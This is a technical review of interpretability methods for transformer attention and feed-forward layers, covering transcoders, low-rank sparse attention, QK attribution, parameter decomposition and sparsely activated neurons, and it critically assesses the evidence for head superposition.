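Jermyn and colleagues called this a "moderate update" towards head superposition. They gave it extra weight because the transcoder mixes attention patterns exactly as in their toy model, where five known features shared two heads. But they regarded the transcoder's performance only as a proxy for the hypothesis, and it could improve for other reasons. The unrestricted version can do everything the single-head version can and more, so it should fit at least as well. Several heads may also serve one feature even when there are enough heads, as in the ICML study's synthetic experiments, where tying each factor to one head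 would also have increased the error. The comparison is good evidence that single heads are often the wrong units, but weaker evidence that a layer has more attentional features than heads.

In a related experiment, Jermyn and colleagues tested whether the choice of what to move depends on where it moves. They trained an autoencoder that ignored attention, then learned how to move its features through single heads. The result was much harder to interpret than a transcoder that learned both together, and its errors were comparable or larger except when very few features were active. They concluded that the two choices are probably linked, which is a reason not to study OV circuits in isolation.

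### One autoencoder for two layers

A computation could also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, which contain the information each head would move from a position. They trained one autoencoder on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both together. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. They considered this significant evidence that attention layers share representations.

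One would expect a saving of half if nearly every feature occurred in both layers, since the joint autoencoder would count each feature once instead of twice. But the same feature can appear in the values of both layers even if their heads use it for unrelated purposes, because value vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, and anything an early layer writes to the stream usually remains there. Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10 because they contained the clearest induction heads, so this pair may also share more than most.

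Jermyn and colleagues combined the two normalised errors by adding them and dividing by $\sqrt2$. If these errors are shares of variance, and the layers vary equally, the correct divisor is 2, and their rule would make the separate autoencoders look about 40% worse than they are. The result suggests that methods limited to one layer will produce redundant results across layers, but it doesn't show that single attentional operations extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat all these experiments as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

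### Low-rank sparse attention

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, comes closest to the abandoned replacement layer. He and colleagues trained it to predict an attention layer's output from its input, using its own attention patterns. Each Lorsa head reads along one direction $w_V^h$ and writes along one direction $w_O^h$:

$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\,(w_V^h \cdot x_s), \qquad \hat y_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z^h_t\, w_O^h.$$

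Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute at each token. A head's activation is a single number, like that of an autoencoder feature, and the terms of the sum show which earlier tokens it came from.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

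He et al. would have preferred one-dimensional QK circuits too, but the error rose sharply when the circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. They therefore kept the QK circuits full-sized and, to limit the number of parameters, had each group of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one. Such a group is much like an ordinary head that can use only a few of its output directions at a time.

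Learning its own attention patterns seems to improve Lorsa's accuracy only slightly. In one test, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained with its own QK circuits, compared with 12.4% when He and colleagues fixed the circuits to those of the original heads. They take the difference to mean that Lorsa learns something the original circuits lack.

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of heads for arithmetic. For "36+62=", three heads respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads respond to the second number. One is active for numbers ending in 2, one for numbers between 55 and 99, and one for numbers between 38 and 63, and only 62 satisfies all three. The model seems to identify each number by combining several rough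 tests, much as earlier work had found for neurons. The agreement between the two methods makes this more credible.

Other heads in the same model each attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or terms of service, from every later token in the sentence. He et al. hypothesize that these heads keep the topic available for later predictions.

In automated scoring, the Pythia-160M Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as features of attention-output autoencoders. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

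He et al. also estimated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. Their main text gives the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads as about 25%, but their detailed breakdown gives about half, with a quarter spread over two original heads, an eighth over three, and an eighth over more. They counted a Lorsa head as spread unless one original head accounted for more than 90% of it, so a Lorsa head with 85% from a single original head would count as spread. In their main example, a Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you" came about equally from two original heads, but both of these are induction heads. This looks more like two heads doing the same computation than like a computation carried out by heads that mainly do something else.

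Lorsa's main weakness is that the heads in a group share a QK circuit, so they aren't fully independent and one can't explain their attention separately. Some groups also contain heads with no apparent connection to each other. Most of the Lorsa heads never became active, although Wang and colleagues later reported that their method of choosing starting directions also reduces this problem. Lorsa replaces one layer at a time, so it would miss a computation spread across several layers. Its errors correlated with those of autoencoders for the same layer, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same things.

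### Splitting the attention score into pairs of features

Most of these methods don't explain why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with QK attribution, which HeadVis later used to study individual heads. QK attribution splits the attention score into terms that each pair a feature at the current position (the query side) with one at the earlier position (the key side), plus error terms for what the features don't capture.

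Connecting these terms to an attribution graph also requires knowing which heads carried each connection. If 10 layers with 32 heads each separate two transcoder features, a signal can pass through one head or none in every layer, which gives $33^{10}$ routes, more than a quadrillion. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. They had also tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output autoencoders, but the errors accumulated from layer to layer and dominated the graphs. With residual-stream features, however, connections through feed-forward layers again depend on the particular text, a problem transcoders had solved.

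The method filled both gaps in the earlier attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "Aunt Sally" and a second "Aunt", the heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the important heads, the model named a different aunt. In the question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model had identified the correct answer, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

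When Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others did so if they did not. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

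If 200 features are active at each position, the list has 40,000 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that what a head does can depend on the balance between positive and negative pairs, and that the features that matter most for a head's attention need not be the ones whose information it moves. The pairs also explain only the score, while the attention weight depends on the scores of all other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs for those positions, but have no automatic way to find the ones that drew attention to them instead.

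QK diagonalization, which Jermyn and colleagues developed, tries to shorten the list. It learns new query features $q_i$ and key features $k_i$ and allows each query feature to interact only with its own partner:

$$\text{score}_{ts} = \sum_i q_i(t)\, k_i(s).$$

Training adjusts the features until the softmax of these scores resembles the original attention pattern. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about 1,000 induction features, however many features were available. These included induction on surnames and on syllables that start with C or K. But Jermyn et al. could not reproduce the patterns accurately with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. They suspected that single directions are too small a unit here and moved on to features with several dimensions. The trouble He et al. had with small QK circuits also suggests that single directions are too small.

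Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe "complete replacement models" for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. These combine transcoders for the feed-forward layers with Lorsa for the attention layers, and include a list of the feature pairs that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention.

### Singular vectors of a head

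Another way to split a head's score needs no training. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which for a QK circuit gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_t \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

The vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_k$. This looks like a diagonalized head with at most $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ pairs, but there is no obvious reason for the model's features to lie along these directions.

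*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* explains why a head's singular vectors might line up with features. It adds an attention head to Elhage and colleagues' toy model and trains the head to attend whenever one chosen feature is present at the current position and another is present at the earlier position. After training, the head's top singular vectors pointed along these two features. The paper also proves that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions and only this pair affects the attention score.

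The features moved as well. The two that mattered to the head became perpendicular to all the others, which reduces interference. With 20 such pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, each pair got its own singular vectors, starting with the most important. The match was weaker when the features were spread unevenly, but the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 over a range of unevenness based on GPT-2.

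Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the study tested a prediction that doesn't require knowing them. If a head attends because of a few features, and these lie along singular vectors, then a few terms of the sum should account for the score relative to other positions. In Pythia-160M, one to four of a head's 64 terms were typically enough. This count somewhat overstates the sparsity, because a few large positive terms can reach the total even if many others cancel out. But randomly rotating the singular vectors made the score much less concentrated in a few terms, so the sparsity does depend on the directions. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so the result isn't just due to a few dominant directions in the weights.

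These tests used heads already known to take part in the task of choosing between John and Mary, and not all of them gave such short sums. Heads chosen for a clear role in one task may be simpler than most. Singular vectors also have to be perpendicular, so they can't separate more pairs than the head has dimensions. Using them to find candidates within a head takes little compute, but they describe each head separately, so they don't help with a feature spread over several heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small subspaces instead of single directions, which would suit features with several dimensions. They found interpretable subspaces in language models, including some for categories of meaning.

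### Copying in many pieces

Attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. Luger and colleagues object that this splits behaviours such as copying, which need many directions, across many units. Suppose a head copies whichever of 1,000 surnames it attends to. This is one simple rule, but a unit with one output direction can't represent which surname was copied. The sparsest description has a separate unit for each surname, since only one then has to be active at a time. Kissane and colleagues did find hundreds of induction features that each predict one particular token.

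Jermyn and colleagues tried to reassemble behaviours split across several transcoder features by grouping features with similar head loadings, since units that belong to one behaviour should move through the same heads. They expected many small groups for rules like skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but the sizes followed a smooth power law whether they asked for few groups or many. Features from a two-layer autoencoder gave similar results. Some groups made sense, such as one for predicting brackets and other delimiters, but the data showed no clear boundaries between behaviours.

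This makes it hard to decide whether a layer has more attentional features than heads. A layer with 32 heads may have enough if induction counts as one feature, but certainly doesn't if every copied token counts separately. The 32,000 heads in a Lorsa layer therefore don't show that the original layer did thousands of different jobs.

Luger and colleagues would prefer units with several dimensions, but these are harder to interpret. They think units with two to six dimensions would be manageable, but some behaviours may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head has. They suggest starting with an easy case, the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links years, pieces of words and line breaks. The task would be to find three heads that each do one of these jobs and together reproduce the original head's output.

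## Splitting the weights into parts that cross attention heads

Transcoders and Lorsa train a new network to imitate a layer, and the new network may compute the same outputs in a different way. Parameter decomposition reduces this risk by dividing the model's own weights into parts. Feed-forward and attention layers both consist of weight matrices, so the same procedure works for both. It leaves the neurons' nonlinearity and the heads' softmax unchanged. A part of an attention matrix can extend across all the heads in a layer, which makes the method a natural way to look for computations that heads share.

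### From whole weight vectors to rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors that add up to it. Each vector should represent one mechanism, and the network should need only a few of them on any input. The method searches the weights because training encodes the network's mechanisms in them. A vector of weights can also describe a mechanism that spans many neurons, works on features in superposition or needs several dimensions. But each vector is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of memory.

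*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller parts, each confined to one weight matrix, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends this method to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), several of them at the company Goodfire, applied a stricter version to a complete language model. They call it adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It approximates each matrix as

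$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top.$$

Part $c$ outputs $u_c$ scaled by the dot product of its input with $v_c$, much like a neuron without a nonlinearity. Unlike a singular value decomposition, VPD can have more parts than the matrix's rank, because the matrix may handle more features than it has dimensions. A leftover part holds the difference between the matrix and the sum of the other parts, and training keeps it small.

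A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form. VPD looks for one in which few parts matter on any input and the rest are removable. A second network, trained at the same time, gives each part a score $g_{t,c}$ between 0 and 1 at each position $t$. A score of 1 means the part has to stay, and a score of 0 means that one can remove it wholly or partly. Training penalises high scores, and tests them by running the model with altered weights:

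$$W'_t = \sum_c m_{t,c}\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_{t,c} = g_{t,c} + (1 - g_{t,c})\, r_{t,c}.$$

A part with a score of 1 keeps its full strength, while one with a score of 0 has strength $r_{t,c}$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Ideally, the altered model's predictions would match the original's for every choice of $r$. There are too many choices to check, so training uses some random ones and some from an adversarial search, which adjusts $r$ step by step to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The 2025 method used only random choices, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that an adversarial search could make its decompositions predict worse than chance.

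Removing parts in any combination is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one part adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

However, a completely free search would be too strict. In constructions like those of Linsefors and Bushnaq, inactive circuits cause small errors that mostly cancel. A search could remove only the circuits with negative errors, and the remaining errors would add up. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of texts, which restricts the search to flaws that affect many inputs.

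The scoring network, which determines which of the original model's parts matter, is itself a large and unexplained model. It is an eight-layer transformer that reads the activations from every layer and at every position, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the 28 million that VPD decomposes.

### Why narrower parts fail the test

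Dictionaries of learned features tend to split broad features into narrow ones as they grow. A small example shows why VPD discourages this. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged, and the signal always has one of three directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ or $d_3$, at 120 degrees to one another. Two perpendicular parts can do the copying, but both may matter at once. A split version would have one part for each direction, $d_k d_k^\top$, and only one of them would seem to matter at a time. Here is what the split version produces when the input is $d_1$:

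| Parts that are on | Output |
|---|---|
| First | Correct |
| First and second | 32% too long and 19 degrees off |
| All three | 50% too long |

The second and third parts both respond to $d_1$, so they aren't removable in every combination. The leftover part would correct the output if every part were on, but VPD requires the leftover part to be removable too. The two perpendicular parts meet the requirement because a part contributes nothing when it isn't needed for the signal.

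Training also has to prevent the opposite mistake, where one part does several unrelated jobs. The penalty on scores doesn't help, since it is the same for one part that matters at 100 positions as for two that matter at 50 each. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions. If all scores are 0 or 1, the added penalty for a part that matters at $N$ positions in a batch is $N \log_2(1+N)$, up to a constant. That is 666 for the single part and 567 for the two together, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

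To test whether parts split into several similar ones when more are available, the researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times as many parts as in their main experiment. VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 parts each time, whereas the number of features that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The researchers also looked for parts or features with more than one close match in a larger decomposition, where a close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output vectors. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match, compared with 2.7% of the parts in the smallest VPD run.

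The second comparison is less convincing because VPD's parts vary more between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the output vector of a part had an average similarity of 0.48 with its closest counterpart in another run, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. Many of VPD's parts may therefore have had no close match, let alone two. The researchers doubt that there is a single correct decomposition, since a network's weights may allow many equally faithful ones.

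### What the parts preserve

The main experiment used a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, including the embeddings, which VPD did not split. VPD split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 parts. Each feed-forward input matrix, for example, had at least four times as many parts as its rank. After training, 9,972 parts were live, with an average score above one in a million. About 205 parts had a nonzero score at a typical position, or roughly nine per matrix.

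How well these parts reproduce the model depends on what happens to the other parts. The last column below shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. All rows except the first omit the leftover part.

| Parts that are on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
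| All parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| All parts, each at the strength of its score | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing all the parts with a score of zero increases the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. The model still writes similar text without them, but the 205 parts don't account for everything it has learned.

The adversarial search shows a more serious weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the search moved the model's predictions from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the altered model was giving extremely low probabilities to tokens that the original model predicted. The search could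 change only what the scoring network had marked as at least partly removable, and it had to use the same changes for all 128 texts in the batch.

The parts can therefore be removed in most combinations but not all. This matters because Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of parts explains one text and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right predictions on both. The researchers don't know how much robustness this requires. They suggest it may be enough for the decomposition to withstand the removals a researcher would actually want to make, though they expect that much greater robustness is possible.

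Several parts in a feed-forward layer responded to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". To test the meaning of one of these parts directly, the researchers changed its output vector to favour the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning a small addition to the same matrix on 947 examples worked better than this edit and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have parts devoted to emoticons, so the result may not be typical.

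### Transcoders under the same objective

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active units, whether the team counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or active parameters. But VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's output, so the team also trained transcoders to preserve the final predictions.

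The researchers trained the transcoders in three ways. Some received the original model's activations as input, and others received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third version, each transcoder was trained to replace its own layer while the other layers stayed unchanged. They tested every version under all three conditions. The table shows the increase in loss when all four layers are replaced, for the first two versions of the transcoders with one dictionary per layer. Where training and test conditions matched, the table gives the best result.

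| | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD was no longer the best under every condition, but its results were similar under all three. The most robust transcoders were those trained to replace one layer at a time. They increased the loss by only 0.13–0.19 when they replaced a single layer, but by 0.56–0.99 when they replaced all four. The other transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each layer, so a low loss in one column is weak evidence of faithfulness. VPD's advantage is its stability, which probably comes from training on many kinds of partial removal.

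VPD's parts were also about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. To test this, researchers had a language model find the one text in a set that did not activate a given part or feature. The model did about equally well for both methods once the researchers ignored scores below 0.1.

### Larger models

It is not clear that VPD works on models larger than the 67-million-parameter one, which is about half the size of GPT-2 small. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tried it on one matrix in each of three models. It used a similar test with five texts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model found the odd text for 37% of VPD's parts in GPT-2 small, but only 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring low scores did not help in the two larger models.

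Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It learns a sparse dictionary of activations at the same time as the parts, and each dictionary feature switches one part on or off. Training also compares the result with the matrix's output, a more direct signal than the predictions of a model with dozens of layers. When they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

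These results come from the designers of a competing method, and VPD's performance depends on several settings that need tuning for each model. Their method drops the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, so it lacks VPD's protection against feature splitting. Its learned dictionary makes it closer to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues describe as a special case of their approach.

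### Previous-token attention in several heads

In attention layers, VPD decomposes the query, key, value and output matrices of all heads together. A query part therefore reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to the queries of every head. If $u_c^h$ is the portion of its output vector that belongs to head $h$, the head's attention score, before scaling, is approximately a sum over pairs of query and key parts:

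$$\text{score}^h_{ts} \approx \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\left[(u_c^h)^\top R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}^h\right](v_{c'} \cdot x_s).$$

Here $c$ runs over the query parts and $c'$ over the key parts. The rotation matrix $R_{t-s}$ encodes the distance between the two positions. The term in square brackets therefore gives the strength of each pair of parts in each head at each distance, regardless of the text.

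Bushnaq and colleagues focused on the model's second attention layer, which has six heads, 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts. Head 1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Most of the other heads also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly.

Query part 316 and key part 329 are responsible. They have the largest weights of all the query and key parts in the layer, and they matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their weights are largest in head 1 but are also substantial in other heads. In several heads, the pair adds most to the attention score at short distances and little or nothing at longer ones.

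When the researchers then removed query part 316 from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part had no clear effect. Subtracting only the interaction between parts 316 and 329 from the attention scores had a similar effect to removing part 316. This is good causal evidence that one query part and one key part produce previous-token attention across several heads.

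The heads don't seem to copy the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read from the residual stream, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. The overlap was about what they would expect for random matrices, or slightly lower. They suggest that several heads may be able to move more information from the previous token than one could. Each head in this model reads at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the five heads involved could together read up to 640.

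Query part 316 also interacts with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This interaction directs attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences. It reaches only a few tokens back in some heads and much further in head 4. Bushnaq and colleagues traced it by isolating its contribution to the attention scores, but they don't report how removing it affects the model.

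A third behaviour uses fewer heads. Query part 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its two main partners respond to "it" and to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mostly in head 3 and less in head 5. They sometimes also connect a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* asked whether VPD depends on each part mattering on only a few tokens, since the most important circuits may be active much of the time. One of the researchers replied that the previous-token parts are active almost everywhere and VPD still found them. But if many circuits in one layer were active at every position, VPD would have trouble separating them. Query part 316 could combine several such circuits.

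### Has anyone confirmed head superposition?

Whether these findings demonstrate head superposition depends on how the term is defined. Bushnaq and colleagues use it only when a layer spreads its computations across a smaller number of heads. They describe previous-token attention as distributed across heads but don't claim that it is in superposition.

Meeting their standard would require a way to count computations. The layer has 15 live query parts and only six heads, so it would qualify if each query part were a separate computation. But part 316 contributes to two behaviours, and the two partners of part 308 detect overlapping sets of phrases. Each part also reads and writes only one direction, so a single computation that needs several directions will appear as several parts. The researchers describe three behaviours in detail, fewer than the six heads.

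The following month, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They probably knew of the VPD work, because Bushnaq and colleagues thank three of them for technical discussions. Their standard is a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are examined together. Previous-token attention doesn't meet it, because head 1 is easy to recognise as a previous-token head on its own, and most of the other heads visibly favour recent tokens too. Attention to phrase boundaries is a somewhat better candidate, because most heads mix it with other behaviours. But it is still visible in several individual heads, and there is no removal experiment for it.

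Neither standard is sufficient on its own, because head superposition in the strict sense requires both more jobs than heads and jobs that depend on several shared heads. The VPD results meet part of the second condition, since previous-token attention involves several heads, and some of these also attend to phrase boundaries or detect "it is". However, the heads may not depend on one another. If each moves different information from the previous token, they could be doing separate jobs that share a rule about where to attend. Removing query part 316 disrupts that rule in all the heads at once, so this test can't distinguish one job spread across five heads from five similar jobs.

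Earlier evidence has the same gap. Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition", based largely on the worse results they got when they tied each learned unit to a single head. A year later, HeadVis, which Jermyn co-wrote, still listed the phenomenon as unconfirmed. The available evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a small language model controls attention in several heads through shared weights.

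VPD could help with the search because it shows how strongly each part affects each head. A good candidate would be a pair of query and key parts that contributes only weakly to any one head's attention but clearly affects the model's predictions across all heads. Such a pair would be the attention counterpart of the Hebrew feature that Luger and colleagues hope to find.

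## Feed-forward layers trained to use few neurons at a time

Transcoders, Lorsa and parameter decomposition all start from a trained model. The alternative is to train a model whose neurons are easier to describe, for instance by allowing only a few of them to be active on each token, a constraint called activation sparsity. With so few active, a layer can't spread each feature over a hundred neurons, as some constructions for computation in superposition do. Activation sparsity doesn't limit connections, so every neuron can still read from and write to the whole residual stream.

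### Softmax linear units

In an early attempt, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons of a layer compete with one another. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}},$$

where $x_i$ is the input to neuron $i$ and the sum covers the neurons of the layer. Large inputs suppress small ones, so four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) have activations of about (2, 0, 2, 0). An input concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter.

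Replacing the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit (SoLU) made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after the SoLU removed this loss in performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters. Raters spent a minute or two on the strongest activations of each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They found a plausible explanation for about 60% of neurons in the SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. At the largest model size, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60.

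The normalisation also undid some of the suppression. It divides by the overall size of the activations, so it gives the same result for (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) as for (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread over many neurons can therefore affect later layers strongly even when its activations are tiny, as long as no feature with its own neuron is active. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common among weak activations after the normalisation than before it, although this check was informal and not blind.

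Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to find and probably hides others. They also saw the recovery in performance after adding normalisation as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because the model could again use features spread over several neurons. But they had originally added the normalisation to improve training, which could explain part of the recovery. They later lost confidence in the ratings because these covered only the strongest activations.

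### Why a stricter limit may not be enough

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they imagined a layer with a single neuron that is either on or off, and texts that each have exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, with each feature followed by its own token.

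If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly, but the rest of the time three tokens are equally likely. Its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so training on next-token prediction favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models.

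However, the example depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, A, B and C could each have one, D would be indicated when all three were inactive, and the loss would be zero. A much wider layer might therefore have far fewer polysemantic neurons, even if text contains too many rare features for each to get its own neuron.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined a strict limit with very wide layers. Their model has five layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and ordinary attention with eight heads per layer. Each feed-forward layer computes

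$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big),$$

where TopK keeps only the $K$ largest activations, as in TopK autoencoders. Unlike in SoLU models, no later normalisation can restore the small activations, because they are exactly zero.

The researchers trained 35 versions on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. The versions had between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer, with $K$ set to 8, 16, 32 or 64, or with no limit. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight, or about one in a thousand, are active on each token.

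To score the neurons, a language model described 100 of them and then used each description to tell which passages activated the neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
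| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's advantage over the dense model of equal width is far too large to be chance, so width alone doesn't explain it. But TopK also changes what the test measures, because a sparse neuron counts as inactive whenever it is not among the top eight, while a dense neuron's weak activations still count as activity. The test samples stronger activations more often for every model, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

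Applying the same cut-off to a dense model that has already been trained would show how much the cut-off matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did something similar with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The model's ordinary neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but did worse than the features when the test covered the whole range of activations. Part of the Sparse Transformer's high score may therefore come from discarding weak activations, though the model has also learned to predict text without them.

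Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story. Some descriptions fit less well at lower activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash after a phrase like "something they had never seen before". At about half its maximum activation, it responds to the "a" in "something strange - a broken wheel", which fits fairly well. At a tenth of its maximum, the published examples include the "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

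A test on chess doesn't need descriptions, because the position on the board provides known features to look for. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small transformers on written records of games and measured how well single neurons indicated properties of the board. Wider layers did better, and sparser activity usually helped, but the sparsest setting was not always the best, so reducing $K$ does not always make neurons clearer.

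### What sparsity costs

At a given width, a stricter limit makes predictions worse. Across the 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with

$$\mathcal L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015} \approx 1.03$. To compensate, the layer has to be wider by a factor of $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$. For example, a model with 3,600 neurons per layer and 64 active should do about as well as one with 8,192 and eight active.

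The formula isn't precise enough to settle such small differences in loss. For the main model, it gives a loss of 1.44, while the measured loss was 1.466, an error about half as large as the whole effect of reducing $K$ from 64 to 8. Very wide layers also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons and eight active at a time, 22.9% were almost never active, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

The sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the dense model with the same loss, which has 1,024. Using only eight of them at a time doesn't save much computation, because the model has to compute the inputs of all 8,192 to find the top eight.

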